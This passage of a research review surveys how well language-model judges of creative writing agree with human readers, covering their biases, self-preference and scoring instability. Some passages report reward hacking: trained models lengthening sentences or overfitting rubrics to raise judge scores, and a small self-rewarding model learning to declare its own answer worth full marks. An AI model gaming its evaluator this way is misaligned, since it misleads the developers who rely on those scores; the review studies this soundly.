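| Synthetic Mirror: human text against AI text | 8 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Art or Artifice: long stories by people and AI | 56 | 85 | 73 | 81 |
| LAMP: AI paragraphs and experts' edits | 38 | 41 | 57 | 73 |
| Style Mimic: prize-winning authors against student imitators | 48 | 68 | 47 | 67 |
| LM Arena: AI answers, with crowd verdicts | 55 | 60 | 48 | 51 |
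| Average of the five | 41 | 64 | 65 | 74 |

GPT-4o did worse than a coin toss overall, mainly because it chose the AI text in more than nine out of ten Synthetic Mirror pairs. The detector scored 100% on that set, so the human text must have been the official winner every time, and a program can do very well there by recognising AI prose. Without that set, the averages are about 49% for GPT-4o, 63% for o3 and 68% for the reward model. The specially trained reward model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to four, and the remaining lead comes entirely from LAMP, the source of its training data.

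In a more practical test, the reward model also picked the edit it rated highest out of 20 versions of a draft, and nine professional writers ranked its choice against a randomly chosen edit and the original. Its choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. The model and the writers preferred the same text in only 66% of all pairs, but that is still useful for improving drafts.

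### Ranking whole systems

Developers often care less about any one story than about which model writes best. Ranking models should be easier than judging single stories, because random errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But a consistent bias remains, and it can move a model up or down the ranking.

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, compared model judges with human professionals on marketing ideas. They had 16 models write insights and campaign ideas of up to 50 words each for 100 brands. Then 678 people working in advertising, marketing and strategy compared 11,012 pairs of these responses. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same pairs under three prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers ranked the 16 models by each set of verdicts and correlated the judges' rankings with the professionals'.

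Bhat and colleagues describe the Spearman correlations as typically no higher than 0.35, which slightly understates the judges' performance. The 27 correlations range from 0.04 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, and 11 are above 0.35. Claude 4 Sonnet reached about 0.6 on "wild ideas", the most unconventional type of campaign, under all three prompts. However, with only 16 models to rank, any correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, and only five of the 27 are above that.

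The professionals had no strong ranking for the judges to match. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the best model scored 0.18 and the worst −0.27. By the formula above, this difference of 0.45 means people would prefer the best model to the worst only 61% of the time. The models in between were so close that a new group of professionals might well have ordered them differently. Still, the judges clearly favored o3, often placing it near the top, while the professionals put it in the middle.

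### Poems and unusual uses for objects

Judges have done much better elsewhere. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on 90 poems in three equal groups. The top group came from *Poetry*, one of the most respected poetry magazines, and the middle group from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The bottom group came from a beginners' section of an online forum, where the original compilers had picked poems with no positive feedback. The place of publication served as the correct answer.

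The judges saw 15 poems at a time, five from each group, and ranked them by quality. The researchers repeated this with 100 different selections and averaged the results for each poem. The final rankings had a Spearman correlation with the three groups of 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. In an earlier study, non-expert readers rated the same poems. Their quality ratings had a correlation of −0.33, as they tended to prefer the beginners' poems to those from *Poetry*. Their highest correlation on any criterion was 0.38, for novelty.

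On this task, the judges clearly outperformed people without training in poetry. No panel of poets or editors rated the poems alongside them, so the study can't show how the judges compare with experts. Some of the published poems may also have been in the models' training data, although the models could have identified a poem as typical magazine work without recognising it.

The judges were better at telling the groups of poems apart than at applying the individual criteria. Sawicki and colleagues asked them to rank poems on several criteria, including how different each poem was from other poems and, separately, how similar it was to them. These are opposites, so the rankings should have been roughly reversed. But Claude and GPT-4o each ranked the *Poetry* poems highest and the beginners' poems lowest on both. They seem to have applied one general standard for a good poem, regardless of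 the criterion.

The alternative uses test measures creative thinking by asking for unusual uses for an everyday object. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2024) had four models produce 300 uses for a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip. They asked for common uses, then creative ones, then highly creative ones, for which they gave detailed advice and pressed the model with remarks such as "This is your last chance." The uses for the cotton swab ranged from removing earwax, a common use, to soundproofing the wheels of a model train, a highly creative one.

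The same four models then judged all the uses. Their verdicts correlated with each other at above 0.7 on average, and at above 0.77 with the order that the prompts were meant to produce. The models did not favour their own suggestions. Neither figure measures agreement with people, because no human rated these 300 uses. That expected order is based on an earlier study's finding that such prompts yield more creative answers. Al Rabeyah and colleagues cite other work in which models' scores on this kind of test agreed closely with human ratings, so the judges may well be good at it. A use for a paperclip is only five words long, and its creativity depends partly on its distance from ordinary use, which a language model is well placed to estimate.

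Doing well on this kind of test does not seem to predict success in marketing. Bhat and colleagues had GPT-4o score 16 models' originality on a similar task, and the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.33 with the marketing professionals' ranking.

### Why the results differ

These studies used different standards, and a judge can't satisfy all of them. The amateur readers of the 90 poems and the editors of *Poetry* had roughly opposite preferences, so a judge that matches the editors at 0.87 must disagree with those readers. Fein and colleagues' reward model tests this more directly. It got 78% of Reddit pairs right, but only 52% of pairs across the five sets of the Writing Quality Benchmark. Learning what Reddit users like was little help in predicting what professional writers prefer. A figure for agreement with humans therefore means little unless readers know which humans were used,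 and people's disagreements with each other limit how high it can go.

As on MT-Bench, agreement rises when the works are further apart in quality. When Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model scored two texts within half a point of each other, a professional writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When the scores were more than three points apart, that rose to 80%. The poetry study was designed to include poems of widely different quality, but even there the judges separated published poems from unpublished ones much more easily than they separated the two published groups. With 15 points for first place and 1 for last, Claude gave the *Poetry* poems an average of 11.7, the small-magazine poems 9.1 and the beginners' poems 3.3. In the marketing study, by contrast, the best and worst systems were almost equal.

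The gap in quality between two texts cannot fully explain how well judges choose between them. On WritingPreferenceBench, the gap was typically wider in Chinese pairs, with scores of 3 and 1, than in English pairs, with scores of 3 and 2. Yet the judges did slightly worse in Chinese, averaging about 52% compared with 55% in English.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges do better on short works. Poems and five-word suggestions produced the best results, but judges did poorly on campaign ideas and Persian sentences, which are just as short. o3 had its best score, 85%, on the longest works in any of these studies, the 1,500- to 3,000-word texts in Art or Artifice. The amount of text in one prompt may matter more than the length of each work. When Claude ranked all 90 poems at once, its correlation for quality fell from 0.87 to 0.57.

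In both studies that asked about several qualities separately, judges matched readers more closely on richness of detail than on how a text affected those readers. Readers can point to detail on the page, but an effect such as surprise depends on what each reader expected. A single "creativity" score mixes the two, so its agreement with readers will depend partly on which one the prompt emphasises.

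Averaging made some favourable results look stronger than a single verdict would be. In the poetry study, each poem's final position combined about 17 rankings. When the judges saw one poem at a time and had to name its group, Claude was right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. The alternative-uses study averaged the scores of five uses before comparing them with the expected order. Such averages are fair evidence that a judge can tell groups apart, but a writer who submits the garage story once gets only one verdict on one work.

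These results suggest that judges are much better at separating weak work from strong than at choosing between good pieces. A magazine with a thousand submissions could reasonably expect a judge to find many of the weakest. It would have far less reason to trust the judge's choice between the last two stories, when both are good and the decision depends on the editors' own taste.

### What is known about newer judges

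Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are probably better. Among OpenAI's models, scores on the Writing Quality Benchmark rose from 41% for GPT-4o to 52% for o1 and 64% for o3. When models sorted single poems, the correlation rose from 0.34 for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to 0.62 for GPT-4o. But o3 scored only 48% on WritingPreferenceBench, so progress has been uneven.

A limited search found no study that compares judges released in the second half of 2026 with human readers of fiction or poetry. The closest evidence is from *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), in which GPT-5.1, a somewhat older judge, agreed with two human annotators about which research proposal was more original in roughly 72% of cases. That is similar to the better results on stories, but it comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could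 plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%.

Other recent work compares judges with each other or with themselves. In *POLARIS* (2026), a study of how to train small models to write long stories, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave stories by Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 83.0 and those by GPT-5.4-mini 74.9. When the same judge compared stories in pairs, Opus won only 9% of the time. The two results conflict, so human readers could not have agreed with both.

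For *CineSubBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored AI-written plot summaries, synopses and key messages for 50 films. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 and were within one point of each other 98% of the time. Both judges had the same reference answers and rubric, which makes agreement easier than it would be for an original story.

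## What do judges reward when they assess writing?

Judges agree with human readers more on richness of detail than on surprise or appeal, and at least one gave every AI story full marks. Researchers have suggested that judges rely on easily visible features such as length, mark too generously, or favour text that resembles their own. These tendencies are hard to separate because chatbots usually write long, tidy, detailed answers.

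### How JudgeProfile infers a judge's priorities

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what judges reward by testing which of their answers about individual qualities best predict their overall choices. It used 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same request. The judges picked the better response in each pair and said which one had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and specificity.

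The judges mostly noticed the same differences. When two of them picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons where both gave a consistent answer. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found plan A more insightful. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed pairs, agreeing on 93% of the attributes but only 58% of the winners.

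To explain the split, Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge, using this formula:

P(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d shows which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose d is +1 when A has more and −1 when B has more, b is zero, and only specificity and insight matter. A judge with a weight of 1.0 for specificity and 0.4 for insight gets a total of −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6 for the workout plans, so it chooses A 35% of the time. A judge with the two weights swapped chooses A 65% of the time, even though both judges noticed the same differences.

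The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. They were stable across different halves of the data but differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. The weights summarise a pattern in the choices and don't show how the models made them. Different priorities only partly explain why judges disagreed, because judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

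The same method can steer a judge toward a set of reference verdicts. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to the reference verdicts. Average agreement with the reference on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with unusually clear differences in style reduced the gain from 5.5 points to 4. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, reweighting worked better than retraining the model for all four judges tested, but retraining did better for three of them when it used all the data.

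A rubric gives less control than reweighting because it names the criteria but leaves their weights to the judge. When Cao and colleagues used the same six attributes for both methods, reweighting beat a rubric on three judges and nearly equalled it on the fourth. A magazine might therefore be able to adjust a judge to its own priorities using a few hundred past decisions. But changing the weight on surprise won't help if the judge can't tell which of two stories has the more surprising ending.

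### Length, layout and detail

Layout may sway judges more than length does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Most of the style preferences were for text with formatting such as headings and bullet points over plain prose. Their strength ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where 0 means no preference, while answer order had an effect of at most 0.04.

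The preference for length depended on the judge. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In the reference verdicts used for JudgeProfile, longer responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another.

Rewriting an answer can also change a judge's choice. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, in which GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. Changes in length reversed 36.6% of its choices. Some rewrites may have made an answer better or worse, so some reversals may have been correct. Lists are rare in fiction, so this bias probably matters more for essays and reports than for the garage story.

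The company No More Marking uses AI judges to compare pieces of writing by schoolchildren. Daisy Christodoulou, its director of education, and Chris Wheadon, its chief executive, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that these judges agree with human judges on creative writing 82% to 83% of the time, while two human judges agree with each other about 85% of the time. They conclude that the AI judges broadly reward the same qualities in children's writing as people do. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

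The high agreement is encouraging, but No More Marking sells the service, and agreement doesn't show which features the judges respond to. If older pupils write both longer and better stories, a judge that only counted words would often agree with a teacher. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that an AI could be measuring length while people look for something broader, and that teachers might then train pupils to be long-winded. Christodoulou has looked for a way to trick the judges into giving an undeserved top mark and hasn't found one. A stronger test would measure how much agreement remains when the stories are of equal length and by pupils of the same age.

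### Leniency

A generous judge is still useful if it ranks work correctly. Leniency causes trouble when it hides differences between works or benefits some writers more than others. For example, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that an untrained judge gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of worthless critiques by models, but to only 10% of equally worthless critiques by people.

The judge may have mistaken fluency or confidence for quality. But other judge models had already filtered the AI critiques when the researchers built the collection, so the bad ones that remained were partly selected for their ability to fool a judge. After further training, the judge gave none of the worthless AI critiques in the test such a high score.

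Judges can also become more lenient when they have to check too much at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had models check whether chatbot responses broke any rules. When a chatbot encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a ten-year-old, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation of a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when the rule was part of a long list. Every model tested became less consistent as the list grew, almost always in the lenient direction. A rubric with 20 criteria for a story might have the same effect, although this study tested chatbot rules, not literary criteria.

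Hiding the writing from the judge can make its scores closer to human ones. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model turned each response into structured notes on every criterion. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other judges then scored the response from the notes alone. This raised their average agreement with human raters (weighted kappa) from 0.24 to 0.64 on a six-step test of creative problem-solving, and from 0.25 to 0.62 on the originality of short stories.

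In another version, the judges organised their reasoning in a table but still saw the original response. Their kappa was only 0.21, so better organisation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Something in the prose may have misled the judges. But the remedy has a drawback for fiction, because notes on the garage story could record the sisters' quarrel but not the rhythm of the sentences.

### Familiar text and self-preference

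A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), judges tend to give higher scores to text with low perplexity. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so this tendency would explain self-preference without any intention to favour itself. The tendency would be a serious fault in a judge of fiction, since a good story often depends on a word or event that readers didn't expect.

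Models may also prefer their own writing because they recognise it. *manipulating self preference in llms* notes that models can identify their own writing, and that the models better at this have a stronger preference for their own work. But familiarity could cause both the recognition and the preference, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

Using a judge from a different company may not remove the problem. Developers often train models on text written by other models, so a judge may reward habits that a model learned from the judge's own writing. Researchers call this preference leakage. Outsiders can't easily detect it because, as Tech Times points out, most developers don't disclose their training data. Judges also tend to favour models that make errors similar to their own, according to research covered by The Decoder, a technology news site.

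A strong model may prefer its own work because it is better. To separate justified from unjustified self-preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers in maths, factual knowledge and code in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. When only one of the two answers was right, choosing it counted as justified, whichever model wrote it.

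Most of the self-preference of strong models was justified. In maths pairs with only one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because the model's own answer was seldom wrong. Suppose a model's answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. It is then right in 95 of the 99 pairs where it chooses itself (96%), but it also chooses itself in four of the five pairs where its answer is wrong (80%).

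When a model wrongly prefers its own answer, it isn't necessarily showing favouritism. It may be repeating the miscalculation that produced the answer, and would then choose the same wrong answer from any author. Stories have no answer key to settle whether a choice was justified.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by comparing answers of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around a showerhead to clean it.

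The researchers first checked that each model could judge, requiring it to pick the better answer in at least 80% of clearly unequal pairs. They then measured how often it chose its own answer over an equally good one, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that excluded its own answers. More capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

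The method depends on whether the "equal" answers really were equal. The rank correlation between the two scoring models was only 0.66. Three human experts agreed with the equal or unequal label in 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs. Some apparent bias may therefore be a correct preference for a slightly better answer. This could affect the strongest models most, since they are the most likely to detect a difference that the scoring models missed.

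*Beyond the Surface* (2025), an earlier study, found the opposite trend. It compared judges' scores with separate reference judgments and found less self-preference in larger models. The two studies used different measures and different models, and one compared sizes within a family while the other compared capable models from many developers. It remains unclear whether self-preference falls as models improve, but several leading models tested by Yang and colleagues were good at telling better answers from worse ones and still clearly favoured their own.

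A judge's training can also change its scores. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared models trained to have different characters. The judge's character shifted its scores on identical stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family. This fits JudgeProfile, in which judges with different priorities chose different winners. A developer who trains a model to be warm and encouraging may therefore unintentionally change how it marks fiction.

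### Expert writing against model writing

The clearest recent evidence that judges favour AI prose comes from a study of academic papers. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took well-written papers, removed one section from each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. Both models then compared the replacements with the originals, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the AI section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

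Using a rubric made the result worse. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, and the AI section then scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, which rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper. They also penalised human authors for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere, even though omitting a result may improve an expert's introduction.

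Li, Jin and colleagues then looked for rubrics that would score the experts' sections above the AI ones. One model wrote rubrics, a judge used them to score human and AI sections, and another model revised the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the human scores relative to the AI scores. This last model was given the cases where the rubrics had failed and told to reward real quality, not superficial signs of human authorship. Within seven rounds, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0 on papers held back from this process, while that of the AI sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section.

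This shows that a judge can apply criteria that favour expert writing, even if it doesn't choose them by default. But the method assumes that the human section is better, which may not be true of every paper, and the rubrics could be detecting human prose instead of quality. To test this, the researchers sorted the human papers by quality. The best scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, the middle group 0.95 higher and the weakest 0.37 higher. This pattern suggests that the rubrics measure quality to some extent, but they may also reward signs of human authorship, since even the weakest human papers scored higher than GPT-5.6.

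A good rubric also needs a capable judge. With the improved rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, three stronger judges favoured the human text, but the small model Qwen3.5-27B still favoured the AI text.

### Training a model against a judge

A judge's bias matters more when developers use the judge to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several versions of a passage, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. Suppose a judge gives stories about a garage an extra half point for listing more of the objects inside. Someone reading the scores might never notice, but after thousands of rounds of training, the model will have learned to write lists of objects.

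Li, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with their improved rubrics, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. When continuing stories from published books, the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the original author's text scores 10. The best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. On Wikipedia articles, training raised Qwen3.5-27B's score only from 2.7 to 4.0. In a small blind test, the researchers preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's by 19 to 1, and its sections of academic papers by 16 to 2. These are large improvements, but the researchers were the only readers, and they compared the trained model only with the original model.

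Training also produced changes that the judge didn't penalise. This table shows some of them for stories, along with the effect of a second reward, calculated by a simple program, for matching the style statistics of the human text:

| | Human authors | Before training | Trained on the judge's scores | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (words) | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
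| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Judge's score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the judge alone, the model came to write sentences about 10 words longer on average than the human authors' sentences. The judge gave the same score to the version with more natural sentences, so its score barely reflected a difference that many readers would notice on the first page.

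A model can also learn to satisfy one rubric at the expense of others. After the first round of training on academic papers, Qwen scored 11.0 on the rubric used for training, higher than the human authors, but its score on a second rubric not yet used in training fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Li, Jin and colleagues reversed the drop by training on both rubrics, which suggests that developers need to keep revising the criteria as a model learns to meet them. They also had to set a word limit, because in early trials models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to earn higher scores.

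When a model's own ratings are the only check on its writing, training can teach it to praise its answers instead of improving them. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a very small model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained it on those ratings. In one of the toy project's 60 runs, the model learned to announce that its answer was complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10".

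### Does written reasoning help?

Written reasoning helps a judge most when there is a definite mistake to find, such as an error in a maths problem that the judge may catch by working through it again. In the study of checkable tasks, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps judges is weaker for creative work. WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench gave conflicting results, and reasoning didn't help the four judges that Wang and colleagues tested. Their average kappa on the creative problem-solving test was 0.22 with reasoning and 0.24 without. The judges in *Aligning Autoresearch* also had to reason step by step when they compared sections directly, and they still preferred the AI versions. If a judge gives too much weight to coverage, more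 reasoning may only lead it to list more of what the expert left out.

Changing the question or the evidence has worked better than asking judges to think more. Comparing texts on each quality separately reduced self-preference, replacing prose with notes brought scores closer to human ones, and using rubrics based on expert writing reversed the preference for AI sections. But these results don't establish why the judges had those preferences. A judge may favour an AI story because its wording is familiar, because training has taught the judge to value tidy and thorough answers, or because the story is better. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need stories that expert readers consider equally good but that differ in how predictable the judge finds them.

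## Does the same work get the same score?

A language model can give the same work different scores. Some of this variation is random, because the model generates text partly by chance. The rest comes from choices that may seem unimportant, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and whether the scale goes up to 5 or 10.

### Running the same judgment again

Before giving a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible number. For the garage story, it might assign 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 6. The program then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a second run may give a different score. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable score.

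*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 open models score responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave a response their most frequent score for it only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Even a one-point difference can matter, because most scores were close together.

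Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. Companies process many customers' requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change a close verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests this as a likely cause but didn't test it. In ten runs at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chatbot requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

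GPT-4.1 varied more in Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026). It compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, judging each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. When the test was rerun unchanged at temperature zero, the win, loss or tie changed on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes were in close calls. The result changed on 43% of prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with a clear winner. The total score moved by about one point out of 100, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

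GPT-4.1's verdicts were much more consistent when it didn't write out its reasoning first. Reruns changed 2% to 7% of results, compared with 18% to 21% with reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning can differ between runs. But GPT-4.1 also called many more ties without reasoning, 43.5% compared with 18.5%, so some of the consistency may have come from calling ties instead of picking a winner. The shorter prompt also left out other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

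### Changing the prompt

To measure the effect of new wording, researchers have to subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that gives judges 880 items under two equivalent wordings, identifies this as a central difficulty. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, 26.9% of results changed, only 6.7 percentage points more than on unchanged reruns. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of results, about 19 percentage points more than a rerun, but moved the total score by only 0.18 points. Two judges can therefore produce nearly the same average while disagreeing on more than a third of individual cases.

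More detailed instructions don't always bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.47 when the prompt named the quality to judge. Describing what earned each score added almost nothing. The exception was stories, where moving from a general prompt to a full rubric raised the judges' average correlation from 0.19 to 0.34 on one set and from 0.23 to 0.32 on another. One of these rubrics defined the lowest score for logic as a story "full of absurd things".

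Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when they should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the meaning of rubrics for health conversations but left the conversations unchanged. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 17% did in the set using Gemma and 32% in the set using Llama. A small model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

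### Changing the order

If a judge changes its verdict when two answers swap places, it may be guessing. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges chose the correct answer in 60% to 69% of pairs where swapping the answers did not change the verdict, but in only 47% to 51% of pairs where it did.

Like Qwen 3 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 was repeatable but biased by position. It was by far the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's reruns, but when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of its verdicts depended on the order of the summaries, and in 794 of those cases it chose whichever came second. Order affected only 142 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts, and its preference for the second summary was weaker.

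The order of the criteria in a rubric also matters when a judge scores one piece of work at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), rearranging them changed which candidate ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even the judge with the least bias towards any position changed its top choice on at least 21% of them.

### Changing the scale

Judges often use only the top of a scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, the judges tested by Girrbach and colleagues usually gave the better of two responses more than 8, and several gave the worse one an average between 7 and 8. This bunching produces ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same score in 42% of pairs. A 10-point scale reduced that to 27%, but the share of pairs in which the worse response scored higher rose from 7% to 12%. GPT-4 decided which response in each pair counted as better, so these figures don't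 show which one people would have chosen.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by intraclass correlation, was highest on the 0 to 5 scale (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805).

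The weak result for 0 to 10 may be due to the people as much as the judges. On that scale, the students agreed with each other slightly less than on the other two, while the judges agreed with each other slightly more. The type of task also mattered far more than the scale, as these intraclass correlations for 0 to 5 show:

| Task | Among people | Among judges | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
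| Similarity of two sentences | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Summaries | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The judges agreed far less on the two subjective tasks in the lower half of the table, while people still agreed closely. Having twice as many people as judges probably explains only part of the gap. MT-Bench was also an exception to the general finding about scales, because people and judges agreed most on the 0 to 10 scale, at 0.57. With only 25 items per task, small differences like this may be noise.

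Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested the layout of the scale in more detail. They had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 scales, some deliberately odd, and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. When they compared the 0–5 scale with the other 12, scores differed by more than 10 points in 20% of cases on tasks that call for judgment, 21% on a set of writing tasks and 12% on tasks with checkable answers. Some of these differences would probably have appeared if the model had scored the responses twice on the same scale, but average scores also moved. On Arena-Hard, the average fell from 97.4 to 93.3 when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10.

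The odd scales suggest one reason. Judges have favourite numbers, and these may not match the ends of the scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, although on 0 to 5 it usually gave the maximum. A 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100:

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8

Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent response made its scores less sensitive to the scale. On maths problems, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97% to 72%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to recognise than "correct". Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale.

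Changing the scale can also change what a score means. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale, such as allowing decimals, moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and shifted about 20% of texts between its low, middle and high thirds.

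Toxicity scores changed most. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint. A judge scoring the garage story for surprise from −5 to 5 could make the same mistake, because 0 might mean either no surprise or an average amount. A detailed rubric barely changed this sensitivity.

### Scores that contradict choices

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured score-comparison inconsistency, which occurs when a judge scores one response higher but doesn't prefer it in a direct comparison, or gives two responses the same score but then picks a winner. On a 5-point scale, GPT-4o did this in 28% of pairs.

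A transitivity inconsistency involves at least three responses, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers also counted cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. GPT-4o had at least one inconsistency of this kind in 24% of groups of five responses. Most of the inconsistencies the researchers found involved ties, which are less troubling than circles because two stories can differ noticeably from each other even when each is too close to a third to separate.

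Whole-number scores cause some of the contradictions because they discard information. Suppose a judge takes the most probable score for each of two stories:

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Score given | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First story | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Second story | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 3.7 |

Both stories get a 4. To find the weighted average, multiply each score by its probability and add the results:

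First story: 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.3

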